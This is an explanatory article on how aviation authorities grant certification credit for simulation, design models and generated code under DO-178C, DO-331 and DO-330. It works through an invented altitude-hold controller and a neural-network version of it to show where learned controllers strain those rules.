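# Simulation and Model-Based Evidence in the Safety Certification of Learned Controllers

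## What certification credit is, and what a controller must normally show

In safety certification, a public authority decides whether a product, such as an aircraft, a car or an insulin pump, may enter service. The maker gathers evidence that the product meets the authority's rules, and the authority accepts the evidence or asks for more. Much of the evidence comes from tests on the real product, but some comes from models. For example, engineers run the design of a controller (the part that turns measurements into commands) on a desktop computer before the final code exists, or they fly a simulated aircraft through simulated weather. Authorities accept evidence from models under strict conditions, which they developed for controllers that people design and write line by line.

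Unlike a conventional controller, a learned controller gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded data or in a simulator. It is usually a neural network, which computes its output using many numbers that no engineer chose. Whether the conditions for certifying conventional controllers still work for learned ones depends on what those conditions were meant to ensure. Aviation has the most detailed rules, so this section begins there.

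### Who decides, and what earns credit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. The regulations that apply to an aircraft, plus any special conditions, form its certification basis (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is a plan for satisfying that basis.

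For software, the usual means of compliance is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance, though an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant may propose an alternative if it provides an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

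DO-178C is mostly a set of objectives, around 71 by the count in *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022). An objective is a statement that must hold for the software or for the way people built it, for example that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. DO-178C also suggests activities, such as reviews and tests, and describes the records that count as evidence. Holloway notes in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that an applicant may replace the suggested activities with others if the authority agrees. However, the FAA expects an applicant using DO-178C to satisfy every objective that applies.

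Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence meets, or partly meets, a stated objective. More simulation results therefore earn no credit unless they help meet an objective. The FAA requires applicants who simulate a design to list the review and analysis objectives that simulation will satisfy, alone or together with ordinary reviews, and to justify in detail how it fully satisfies each one. Ordinary review must cover any objectives not on the list. Zietsman (2026) writes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that evidence must support the objective for which the applicant cites it, survive review by someone who did not produce it, and agree with the project's other records.

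### From system requirements to a running program

To illustrate the objectives, this section uses an invented altitude-hold function, which keeps an aircraft at the altitude the pilot has selected. It has five inputs: the selected altitude, the measured altitude, and yes-or-no signals for ground proximity, landing gear up and pilot override. Its only output is a climb-rate correction, which the rest of the autopilot carries out.

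The design has a gain, a limiter and one decision. The gain multiplies the altitude error by 5, so an aircraft 100 feet too low gets a command to climb at 500 feet per minute. The limiter caps the command at 1,000 feet per minute in either direction. The decision is "(ground proximity and gear up) or pilot override", and when it is true the output is zero. An aircraft close to the ground with its wheels up is not landing and something is wrong, so the function should stop issuing commands. An engineer can draw the design as a diagram of a few blocks, which a colleague can read in a minute.

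DO-178C leads from the purpose of such a function to the program on board in a chain of documents:

- System requirements come from outside the software team. One might be that the aircraft stays within 100 feet of the selected altitude in cruise.
- High-level requirements state what the software must do, for example output zero for as long as the override signal is on.
- Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly: subtract, multiply by 5, cap at 1,000. The software's architecture sits beside them.
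- Source code is what the programmer writes.
- Executable object code is the compiled program that runs on the aircraft's computer.

Under DO-178C, people check each level, from requirements down to code, against the one above it. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out to write down the argument that the standard leaves implicit. They found two claims at its core, that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the executable object code satisfies the high-level requirements. They treat the steps in between as grounds for confidence in those claims.

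Traceability is the recorded set of links up and down this chain. It reveals missing functions, where a requirement leads to no code, and extraneous code, which leads back to no requirement. Zietsman notes that extraneous code counts as a finding against the applicant even when it works correctly.

Testing is the main way to find wrong functions. Testers derive cases from the requirements, run the compiled program and check the outputs against those requirements. These tests can miss behaviour that no requirement mentions. Suppose the programmer reused an old file and left in a branch that sets the output to zero above 30,000 feet. If no test goes that high, the tests will not reveal the branch. Structural coverage analysis addresses this by recording which parts of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. The stray branch shows up as code that never ran, and the team then has to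 account for it. Holloway stresses that this analysis measures how thorough the tests were and helps expose unintended functions, but is not itself a form of testing.

Unintended functions deserve this attention because, as Rushby observes, they and malfunctions are often more serious than loss of function. Having to fly by hand when an altitude hold quits is a nuisance for the pilot, but an altitude hold that commands an unwanted descent could kill people.

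None of this catches a requirement missing from the top of the chain. DO-178C covers whether the software is correct, and Holloway shows that correctness amounts to safety only on the assumption that the requirements given to the software team already include everything safety needs. A separate system safety process has to ensure that they do. The software team helps by sending back any derived requirements, those it had to add along the way, so that the safety engineers can look for new hazards. Holloway and Graydon write that if the system requirements are bad, following DO-178C may simply produce a correct implementation of them. The assumption that the requirements are complete matters more for learned controllers than anything else in the chain.

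### Levels of rigour, and why they are not failure rates

The safety process also determines how much evidence the software team must provide. Engineers classify the worst result a malfunction could have, using the same failure classes as *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on system safety assessment. That classification sets the software's design assurance level, or DAL.

| Level | Worst effect of a malfunction | What the developer must show |
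|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | No objectives apply |
| D | Minor | The two core claims, with configuration control and quality assurance; no structural coverage |
| C | Major | Also low-level requirements, source code checks, written standards and a first degree of structural coverage |
| B | Hazardous | Also more structural coverage, and independent checking of many results |
| A | Catastrophic | Also the strictest coverage measure, and independent checking of still more results |

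Requirements do not increase evenly from one level to the next. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, level D has two planning objectives and level C adds five more. Level B requires independence for ten objectives outside test coverage. For example, the person who confirms that the source code complies with the low-level requirements must not have written the code. Almost everything that level A adds concerns confidence in the result. Suppose that the safety assessment puts the altitude-hold function at level A, because the function can steer an aircraft towards the ground.

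A program's DO-178C level sets how rigorous the work on it must be. Engineers can measure and combine the failure rates of mechanical and electronic parts, but Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. The stray branch in the example doesn't wear out or strike at random. It is there from the first flight and acts every time the aircraft passes 30,000 feet. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to any level, even level A, and safety engineers may not use a level as a failure rate in their calculations.

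Confidence in that work rests largely on its record. When Holloway wrote in 2012, nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 complicate the record. In both, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, though the fault lay more in the software's requirements than in its coding. Critics had doubted the effectiveness of certification standards even before the crashes. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) combines a literature survey with interviews of 18 experts on DO-178C and on a security standard. The survey found an expert who called belief in the effectiveness of such standards "superstition, not science or engineering".

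A good record for the whole process also doesn't show which parts of it are responsible for that record. Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason for many of the objectives in DO-178C or its supporting document. The committee that wrote the objectives broadly agreed that nearly all of them were necessary, but not on why. This caused little trouble while every applicant was writing ordinary code. It matters more when an applicant wants to substitute a different kind of evidence, because it is hard to show that the substitute serves the same purpose if nobody wrote the purpose down. Structural coverage is one of the objectives whose purpose is better documented.

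### Two things called simulation

Engineers use the word "simulation" for two activities that earn credit by different rules.

Controller simulation means running a model of the controller itself, before or instead of its final code. For the altitude hold, an engineer feeds the block diagram an error of 400 feet and checks that it returns 1,000 feet per minute, because 5 times 400 is 2,000, which is over the cap. The simulation need not include an aircraft. It tests whether the design meets the high-level requirements, and it counts toward certification only if the design, test cases and expected results are themselves correct. The aviation rules for controller simulation are in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development.

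In environment simulation, the engineer models the world the controller acts on, including the aircraft's response, the air and the lag in the altimeter. Each command changes the simulated altitude, which feeds back into the controller. This tests whether an aircraft under this controller would hold its height. The result is only as reliable as the model of the world, so Shankar and colleagues require models of the aircraft, its sensors and its operators to approximate real behaviour with sufficient accuracy.

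How hard it is to model a system depends on the equipment. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of detecting other aircraft. Engineers understand the physics of radar well enough to model every step from the emitted pulse to the detection, but lighting and weather alter a camera's image in more ways than anyone can practically model.

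Credit of one kind does not carry over to the other. Even perfect simulations of the controller cannot show that a gain of 5 makes a particular aircraft oscillate. Nor can an excellent flight simulator show that the compiled program on board behaves like the desktop version of the controller. The two kinds are easy to confuse with learned controllers because developers often train and test the network inside an environment simulator, where a good score depends on both the network and the simulated world.

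### The same function as a network

Suppose that a second team builds the altitude hold as a neural network. It has the same five inputs and one output, with two hidden layers of 64 units each between them. Each hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The first hidden layer has 5 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 384 parameters. The second has 64 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 4,160. The output has 64 weights and one bias. The total is 4,609 parameters, far fewer than the millions to billions in the image networks that Gariel and colleagues have in mind.

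The team flies the network through many simulated flights, scores each one for small altitude errors and gentle commands, and lets a training program adjust the parameters until the scores stop improving. The team then freezes the parameters, which makes the network an ordinary fixed function that gives the same output whenever it gets the same five inputs. Zietsman attributes the breakdown of DO-178C for AI partly to non-deterministic output, which is true of a chatbot that picks its words by sampling but not of a controller with fixed weights running on deterministic code. This controller is difficult to certify for two other reasons.

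The network is opaque, meaning that a reviewer cannot read its internal structure as a set of intended functions. The program that runs it is short and readable, and each line traces to a requirement to multiply and add, but the controller's effect on an aircraft depends on the network's 4,609 parameters. A reviewer can point to the pilot override in the block diagram, but in the network the override signal enters through 64 weights in the first layer and then mixes with all the other signals, so no group of parameters is dedicated to the override. The network may well respond correctly to the override in every test, but a reviewer cannot determine from its parameters why it does so or when it would stop.

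Its specification is also incomplete, because the written requirements cover only some situations. The second team has the system requirements and perhaps a few firm high-level ones, such as the cap of 1,000 feet per minute. Everything else it wants exists only as a scoring formula and a collection of simulated flights. Suppose the ground-proximity signal flickers on for a tenth of a second during a climb with the gear up. The block diagram specifies an output of zero for that tenth of a second. The second team wrote nothing about flickers, so it has no requirement for judging whether the network's output is right or wrong.

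The altitude hold example is a little artificial, since the block diagram is itself a complete specification and a team that had it would have little reason to train a network. The example has to assume that the second team doesn't have the diagram. People use networks where no such diagram is available. Gariel and colleagues, who work on detecting aircraft in camera images, give "performs well, regardless of weather conditions" as an example of a property that is difficult or impossible to state formally.

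Opacity and an incomplete specification are separate problems, and either is easier to handle alone. Engineers can check an opaque network by comparing its outputs with the right answers, provided the specification is complete. When the specification has gaps but the design is readable, a reviewer can ask whether each function belongs there. A learned controller usually has both problems, so the reviewer can neither read the function nor fully look up what it should do.

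## Credit for simulating the controller's design model

By the early 2000s more engineers were designing control software as block diagrams, in tools that can run a diagram on a desktop computer as soon as it is drawn. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the software standard, gave them little guidance. The authorities worried about how faithfully a model represented the software, how to trace requirements through it and how to verify it. According to TASKING's *DO-331/ED-216 Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement* (2026), a web page from a company that sells test tools, the Certification Authorities Software Team set out these problems in a 2002 position paper, CAST-16.

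The committee that revised DO-178B kept models out of the core standard and dealt with them in a supplement. RTCA's *Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-331, carries the same date as DO-178C itself. It adds objectives to the core standard and modifies others, so an applicant cannot use it alone. Its European number is ED-218. (The ED-216 in TASKING's title belongs to the supplement on formal methods.)

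### Specification models and design models

A design model expresses low-level requirements, software architecture or both, in enough detail for a programmer or code generator to produce source code from it. The altitude-hold diagram, with its gain of 5, its limiter and its one decision, is a design model. A specification model expresses high-level requirements without specifying the design. For the altitude hold, it might be a diagram of two modes, holding and inhibited, with the conditions for switching between them but no gain or limiter.

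EASA wrote its own rules for models in a 2011 draft memorandum, while the committee was still finishing DO-331. The draft is useful because it gives reasons for its limits. Under it, EASA would treat any model that contains design details as a design, whatever the applicant called it. The draft originally used "formalized requirements" and "formalized design", but software engineers already used "formal" for languages exact enough to support mathematical proof, which running a block diagram on a desktop computer does not provide. After two commenters objected to this conflict with existing usage, EASA switched to "specification model" and "design model".

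DO-331 gives five example arrangements of requirements, models and code, which correspond to five life cycles in EASA's draft. All of them end in source code.

| Example | At system level | Software high-level requirements | Software design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements allocated to software | Text, from which the team develops the model | Design model |
| 2 | Requirements from which the team develops the model | Specification model | Design model |
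| 3 | Requirements from which the team develops the model | Specification model | Text |
| 4 and 5 | Requirements from which the team develops the model | One design model does both jobs | The same design model |

Two of the life cycles in EASA's draft each have a single design model, which either the systems engineers or the software engineers may build.

Every arrangement has requirements above the model. *DO-178C / ED-12C Model Based Supplement* (Lionne, 2011), by a co-chair of the subgroup that wrote DO-331, calls these the model's parent requirements. The team should develop a model from a complete set of requirements and constraints that lie outside it. The altitude hold fits example 1, where the parents are the written high-level requirements, such as zero output while the override is on.

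Examples 4 and 5 appear to let an applicant skip a layer of requirements. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, complained to EASA that the same draft advised against merging high-level and low-level requirements into one document, yet let a single model replace both in these examples. EASA replied that the two parts were consistent because the rules for models added activities that gave similar assurance. Lionne's slides show the extra work required when one model holds both levels. The applicant must show separately that the executable object code complies with the model and with the model's parents, and that it is robust against both.

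DO-331 also gives no guidance on models developed or used only for verification, according to the scope statement of EUROCAE's *Model-based development and verification supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012). DO-331 therefore covers the altitude-hold diagram but not a simulated aircraft built only to test the diagram.

### From a requirement to an accepted simulation result

The applicant first claims credit in the plan it submits to the authority before the work begins. The plan must list and justify the review objectives, as the FAA asks. It must also state which requirements, with their tests and test coverage, the team will address on the model and which it will test on the target, the flight computer. EASA's draft adds that a simulator used for credit may itself need to be qualified as a tool.

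The team then writes simulation cases, each with inputs and an expected result, and procedures for running them. The expected results must come from the parent requirements. One case for the override requirement puts the aircraft 400 feet below the selected altitude with the override on, no ground-proximity signal and the gear down. The expected output is zero. EASA's draft also requires robustness cases, which feed the model abnormal inputs. If a broken altimeter reports 200,000 feet, the expected result still comes from the requirement that caps the command at 1,000 feet per minute in either direction.

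Next, someone reviews the work. DO-331 added three objectives for this when the team simulates a design model: MB.14 concerns the simulation cases, MB.15 the procedures and MB.16 the results. MB.8 to MB.10 do the same job for specification models. In EASA's draft the review checks that

- the cases are correct, and cover both normal and abnormal conditions;
- every requirement that the team means to verify by simulation has at least one case;
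- the procedures and expected results reproduce the cases accurately;
- the results are correct, and someone has explained every difference between expected and actual output.

Notes under four tables in DO-331, two on requirements and two on design, could be read to mean that an applicant who reviewed the simulation cases, procedures and results no longer had to meet the original objectives in those tables. RTCA's *FTP1002* (2018), a clarification paper from a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, corrected this. For a design model, the applicant must meet MB.14 to MB.16 in addition to the seven design objectives that simulation can address. For a specification model, the applicant must meet MB.8 to MB.10 in addition to the requirements objectives. The paper is informational and not official policy, but the alternative reading makes little sense, because properly reviewed simulation records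 for the altitude hold would earn credit even if the simulated diagram failed to obey the override.

*Qualified Model Verification*, from MathWorks, which makes the modelling tool Simulink, lists the properties that the seven design objectives cover: compliance and compatibility with high-level requirements, accuracy and consistency, verifiability, and algorithm accuracy. Most of these appear twice in DO-178C, once for the low-level requirements and once for the architecture. Simulation cannot show that the design conforms to the project's standards, suits the target computer or keeps software partitions separate, so people have to check those by review and analysis.

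### Partial credit towards testing

So far the simulation has replaced some of the reviewing. An applicant may also want it to replace some of the testing of the compiled program, and here the rules are tighter. DO-331 treats testing as the main way to verify executable object code, and allows a combination of simulation and specific analysis to satisfy some testing objectives in part. EASA's draft sets these conditions:

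- The design model in the simulation is identical to the one that produced the source code.
- The source code in the simulation is identical to the source code of the final product.
- The applicant identifies every difference between the compiled program in the simulation and the final one, and justifies it.
- The applicant does the same for differences between the desktop environment and the target.

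The plan must again name the objectives, and the cases must pass the same review.

Authorities allow no simulation credit for some testing objectives, and the public summaries are confusing about which ones. TASKING's page summarizes the relevant passage of DO-331 twice. In the first summary, simulation can partly satisfy the objective that the executable object code complies with "high-level and low-level requirements". In the second, compliance with low-level requirements is among the objectives that simulation cannot satisfy.

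The second summary is the right one. EASA's draft allows some credit for compliance and robustness against the high-level requirements, and for test coverage of those requirements. It allows no credit, even partial, for compliance and robustness against the low-level requirements, because the design "cannot be used to verify itself". The DO-331 sentence that TASKING quotes above its second list has a related basis, which is that simulation cases should come from the requirements above the model. EASA's draft came before DO-331 and applied to the older DO-178B, so it doesn't prove what the later text means. However, EASA told commenters that it was trying to incorporate the outcome of the DO-178C discussions, and it later deleted the section because DO-331 covered the subject.

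| Objective | Credit from simulating the design model |
|---|---|
| The design meets the high-level requirements and is accurate, consistent and verifiable | Yes, alone or with reviews |
| The design conforms to standards, suits the target and keeps partitions separate | None |
| The compiled program complies with the high-level requirements and is robust against them; tests cover those requirements | Partial |
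| Tests cover the code's structure, including the coupling between components | Partial in TASKING's summary, though model coverage does not replace structural coverage |
| The compiled program complies with the low-level requirements and is robust against them; tests cover those requirements | None |
| The compiled program is compatible with the target computer | None |

### Why a design model cannot check itself

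The onboard program meets the high-level requirements if the design model meets them and the program does what the model does. Simulation is good evidence that the model meets the requirements, but it gives no direct evidence that the program does what the model does, because the simulation doesn't run the onboard program. The authority therefore gives simulation partial credit toward showing that the program meets the high-level requirements.

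Simulating the design model provides no evidence that the program complies with the low-level requirements. The model contains those requirements, so complying with them means doing what the model does. Simulation could only compare the model with itself, and that comparison can't fail.

Simulation is good at finding drawing mistakes, such as misplaced brackets in the altitude hold. The decision should be "(ground proximity and gear up) or pilot override", but suppose the designer draws "ground proximity and (gear up or pilot override)". The team runs the override case with the aircraft 400 feet low, override on, no ground-proximity signal and the gear down. The requirement gives an expected output of zero. In the faulty diagram the decision is false because there is no ground-proximity signal, so the gain and limiter produce 1,000 feet per minute. The case fails, and the team fixes the diagram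 before anyone has written code.

Now suppose that an engineer works out the expected result from the diagram instead of the requirement. The engineer follows the same inputs through the blocks and gets 1,000 feet per minute. The simulation also returns 1,000, so the case passes. A program built from this diagram would keep climbing against the pilot's override, yet it would comply with its low-level requirements and pass tests against the diagram. Only a check against something outside the diagram can reveal the mistake, which is why DO-331 puts so much weight on the parent requirements.

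The higher-level requirements can be wrong or incomplete. Simulation sometimes exposes this, because an engineer watching the model run may notice behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. EASA's draft mentions early discovery of such problems as a possible benefit. A reviewed set of simulation cases cannot guarantee that discovery, because no cases are written for a missing requirement.

### Errors that appear only on the target

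Suppose the corrected diagram passes all its cases, and the team compiles the same source code for both the desktop and the aircraft. The desktop program stores whole numbers in 32 bits, but the flight computer uses 16 bits, which cannot hold a number larger than 32,767. If the pilot selects an altitude 8,000 feet above the aircraft, the gain multiplies that difference by 5 to get 40,000, which exceeds the limit.

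On the desktop, the limiter reduces 40,000 to 1,000 and the aircraft climbs. On the flight computer, 40,000 does not fit, and on typical hardware it wraps round to −25,536. The limiter turns this into −1,000, so the aircraft descends at 1,000 feet per minute instead of climbing at that rate. The fault first appears at an altitude error of 6,554 feet. No desktop simulation will reproduce it, because the arithmetic there is correct.

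The applicant has met EASA's condition that the two programs have identical source code, but the conditions about the compiled program and the environment are harder to meet. A careful analysis of the differences should list the integer size, and a good engineer would then check for overflow. A test of an 8,000-foot climb on the flight computer would expose the overflow even if no one had thought to check for it.

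Many other errors also depend on the hardware. DO-178C's examples include mishandled interrupts, missed deadlines, stack overflow and contention for a shared data bus. Timing is getting harder to analyze. One commenter on EASA's draft, who had experience certifying cabin-pressure software, pointed out that multi-level caches, branch prediction and instruction pipelines can make execution time vary a great deal. A desktop simulation of the altitude hold has no real-time deadlines, so it cannot show whether the controller would miss one. For these reasons, DO-331 and EASA's draft both allow no credit for simulation in place of hardware/software integration tests, which run the final program on the target.

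QinetiQ thought EASA's draft contained a loophole. In one part, EASA stated that simulation cannot show compatibility with the target, but in another it invited applicants to explain why differences between the simulation and the target were acceptable. QinetiQ argued that a simulator either can or cannot be used to claim credit for target hardware, and that EASA should drop the invitation. EASA declined. It explained that the analysis of differences concerns how much confidence the simulation environment deserves when the applicant seeks credit for testing the program against its requirements, and does not provide credit for the hardware. This answer is reasonable, though it leaves the authority to judge how good a justification has to be.

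### What the regulators require now

The FAA once tried to replace that judgement with a strict test. In its 2013 circular, it told applicants who combined simulation with testing to show that they had detected every error that testing on the target alone could detect. The circular included a matching test for simulation combined with reviews. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013) proposed to apply both tests in Europe, because EASA thought DO-178C and its supplements gave too little guidance on using simulation for credit.

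This standard was very hard to meet. To show that a method catches every error that another method could catch, an applicant needs some account of all the possible errors, and such accounts tend to omit errors like the integer overflow above. In 2017 the FAA replaced the standard with the current requirement to justify each claim in detail, and EASA adopted nearly the same wording. The new text clarifies only the passage of DO-331 on reviews and analyses. For simulation in support of testing, applicants still have only DO-331 itself and whatever they can agree with the authority.

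*Modular model-based development of safety-critical flight control software* (Hochstrasser, 2020) reports that the 2017 European text also repealed EASA's earlier memorandum on software and the 2013 proposal. EASA's explanation of why a design cannot verify itself therefore has no official force today, but DO-331 still contains the limit it explains.

This guidance did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. RTCA's 2011 edition of DO-331 was still current in June 2026, and EASA's text was unchanged in July. RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software*, the page of the user group that corrected the misreading of MB.14 to MB.16, lists errata and a few clarification papers but no new edition.

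Despite these limits, teams simulate for credit mainly because they can reuse the work in later testing. EASA's draft lets a team use reviewed simulation cases as the basis for its tests of the executable object code against the higher-level requirements. TASKING observes that most organisations do some verification on the model and then confirm the results on the target. Hochstrasser, who developed a process for flight-control software at the Technical University of Munich, built this reuse into the testing strategy so that teams would find design flaws earlier and do less rework. He limits the approach to suitable components, such as flight-control algorithms, and leaves operating systems and drivers to ordinary methods.

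### The network under the same rules

The second team, which trained a network to hold altitude, can follow the same procedure up to a point. Suppose it has written two high-level requirements, the cap on the command and the override. It can derive cases from both, run the frozen network on a desktop and have someone review the cases, procedures and results. MB.14 to MB.16 do not depend on how the controller acquired its behaviour. However, whether a set of weights can count as a design model depends on traceability.

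With the network, the team loses the support that reviews give to simulation. In the block diagram, a reviewer can see that the decision forces the output to zero whatever the altitude error is, and a few simulated cases then confirm it. A reviewer can't see this in the network, where the override's effect may depend on the other inputs. A correct zero at 400 feet with the gear down is therefore weak evidence that the output will be zero at 7,000 feet with the gear up. The applicant would have to rely mostly on simulation and justify to the FAA why a finite set of cases fully satisfies a requirement that covers every combination of inputs.

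Most of the network's behaviour has no parent requirement. The team has scores for its simulated flights, but a score is not an expected result, so a reviewer cannot confirm that a case is correct, such as one with a flickering ground-proximity signal.

The team might propose the scoring formula as the missing parent requirements. The formula lies outside the network, so a badly trained network can fail against it, which makes it a better check than comparing a diagram with itself. But training adjusted the network's parameters to raise that score. If the formula rewards the wrong thing, for instance by weighting gentle commands so heavily that the aircraft drifts 300 feet off its altitude, the network learns to drift and still scores well. The formula would need the same scrutiny as any other high-level requirements, starting with whether it complies with the system requirement to stay within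 100 feet.

One condition is that the simulated design must be identical to the one that produces the code. This is easier for the network than it looks, because a team can copy its 4,609 frozen parameters exactly. At four bytes each, they take up about 18 kilobytes. Teams with much larger networks often round the parameters to fewer bits so that the network fits on the target and runs fast enough. The rounded network is a different function from the one simulated earlier, so a team that wants credit towards testing has to simulate the rounded version.

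## Credit for code generated from a model

An engineer who has drawn the altitude hold as a block diagram can write the C code by hand or let a code generator write it. DO-331 applies the same rules to both, since its section on coding refers back to DO-178C, as TASKING points out. Someone therefore has to review the generated code against the low-level requirements, trace it, check it against a coding standard and test it. Only the coding standard may differ, because MISRA, whose rules for C are common in embedded software, publishes a separate set for generated code.

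Much of this work is repetitive, because a generator translates the same block the same way every time. An applicant can skip some of it by showing that the generator is trustworthy, a process known in aviation as tool qualification. The rules are in DO-330, which EASA accepts as a method alongside DO-178C.

### When a tool needs qualification

A verification tool needs qualification when it automates part of the DO-178C process and nobody intends to check its output, according to Rapita Systems. The same principle covers generators, so a generator whose code goes through full review and testing needs no qualification. For other tools, DO-178C sets three criteria, which LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* reproduces:

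- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the standard case.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, where the applicant also uses its output to justify dropping some other verification or development work.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error but has no such wider use.

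Suppose the altitude-hold team buys a tool that searches source code for integer overflow. If the tool only replaces a manual search, criterion 3 applies. If the team also skips its robustness tests with extreme altitudes because the tool found nothing, criterion 2 applies, since those tests could no longer catch an overflow that the tool missed.

The criterion and the software's level together set the tool qualification level, or TQL:

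| What the tool can do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, with other work dropped as well (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error only (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest tool qualification level, nearly as rigorous as level A for software. Pothon (2013) writes in *DO-330/ED-215* that qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software. At TQL-4, the tool's developer must supply some detail of the tool's architecture, requirements that describe all its functions, and evidence that it meets those requirements.

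TQL-5 needs no data from the tool's developer. The user writes down what the project needs from the tool, installs the tool, tests that it meets those needs and analyses its known bugs. FAS, a user group, confirmed in a topic paper that quality assurance still applies.

A tool's qualification applies only to the project whose certification plan names the tool. Vendors can package their evidence for reuse, but each new applicant still has to justify its own use of the tool.

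### What a qualified generator earns

A qualified generator provides confidence that "what is in the model is in the code", as Pothon puts it, but not that the model is right. Pothon warns against using a generator to verify a model. The developer writes every translation rule as a tool requirement, reviews the rules and tests that the generator follows them. This lets the applicant claim credit for six objectives that reviewers would otherwise check on the source code: that it complies with the low-level requirements, complies with the architecture, is verifiable, conforms to standards, is traceable, and is accurate and consistent.

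Engineers must still analyse worst-case execution time and stack use (the temporary memory a program needs), which they can do only once the code exists. They must also confirm that the generator processed every model file, because even a perfect generator produces no code for a file it was not given.

Simulating the design model earns no credit for testing against the low-level requirements, so a qualified code generator is more help here. An appendix to DO-330 describes three ways to meet these test objectives. The team can run the usual tests, or derive its test cases from the requirements used to develop the model. It can also test a representative set of models while qualifying the generator, and then rely on those results for every later version of the software.

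Relying on a representative set saves the most work. For the altitude hold, the set would contain gains, limiters and logic blocks. The team would generate code from them, compile it and test it on the flight computer. If a designer later changed the gain from 5 to 4, the team would not have to repeat the low-level tests. Deciding what counts as representative is difficult. The set has to cover the range of values as well as the kinds of block, because a set that includes gain blocks but never a product above 32,767 would miss the 16-bit overflow described earlier.

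Qualifying a code generator to TQL-1 is expensive, so a team may leave it unqualified and instead qualify a separate tool that checks its code. The checker can miss an error but cannot insert one, so TQL-5 is normally enough. Pothon lists the conditions: the checker must cover all the objectives that apply to the code, the two tools must not share a source of error such as a common library, and the generator must not be able to interfere with the checker. Hochstrasser built automatic code review, static analysis and desktop testing with structural coverage into his process for generated flight-control code.

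### Running the model and the code side by side

Engineers can also check a translation by back-to-back testing, which means running the model and its code on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Part 6 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lists this among the methods for verifying software units and integrated software. The standard grades software from A to D, with D the most demanding, whereas in aviation A is the most demanding. It recommends back-to-back testing at A and B and highly recommends it at C and D.

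The model supplies the expected result, so nobody has to work it out by hand. Engineers set a tolerance and explain any larger difference. What agreement proves depends on where the code runs:

| Comparison | What agreement supports | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model against requirements, on a desktop | The design does what the requirements state | Translation errors |
| Model against code, both on a desktop (software-in-the-loop) | The generator translated the model correctly | Errors in the model, or from the target's compiler and processor |
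| Model against code running on the target processor (processor-in-the-loop) | Generator, compiler and processor together preserve the model's behaviour | Errors in the model, or in the rest of the flight computer |

In the altitude hold, only the test on the target processor exposes the 16-bit overflow. The misplaced brackets around the pilot override pass every back-to-back test because the generator copies them into the code. These tests also show agreement only for the inputs that the team tried.

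### From a trained network to C code

Developers usually train networks in frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which mix several programming languages and interpret much of the program as it runs. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), a set of test problems for verification tools, instead uses generators that turn networks into plain C, because framework code is easy to test but hard to verify with automated tools. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) describes one such generator, designed for small robots and microcontrollers. It writes each weight into the code as a constant and needs only the standard mathematics library.

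The C code for the altitude-hold network is short. It performs 4,480 multiplications and as many additions in loops of fixed length, which a reviewer could check in an afternoon. Its running time barely depends on the inputs, so its worst-case execution time is easier to bound than that of a program with many branches.

ACETONE, a framework developed for aviation, uses this regularity to generate predictable C code for a single processor core. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extend it to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. They treat the network's operations as a graph of dependent tasks, schedule them across the cores with an optimisation method, and check the result by worst-case timing analysis and by measurement. They call ACETONE's single-core code certifiable, referring to how it is built, not to approval by any authority.

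Other compilers skip C and emit machine instructions directly. The code may run faster, but reviewers have no source code to read, and the team has to rely on qualifying the compiler or on testing the final program.

Generating C from a trained network can require manual work. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) did this for two helicopter networks, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. They exported each network to ONNX, an open file format for exchanging networks between tools, and generated C from the ONNX file. They always had to adjust the exported file because the generators supported only some of ONNX's operators. No generator they considered could handle the recurrent layers in the weight estimator, so they rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a modelling tool for critical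 software, and used SCADE's generator.

Along the way, the following can change:

- Number formats. Training commonly uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which a team may round to 16 bits or convert to small integers. Small integers overflow easily.
- Rounding. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, where others round twice. A compiler may also hold an intermediate value at higher precision in a register, or round it by moving it to memory.
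- Operator definitions. A layer's name does not fix every detail of what it computes. Functions such as the exponential are approximations that differ between libraries.
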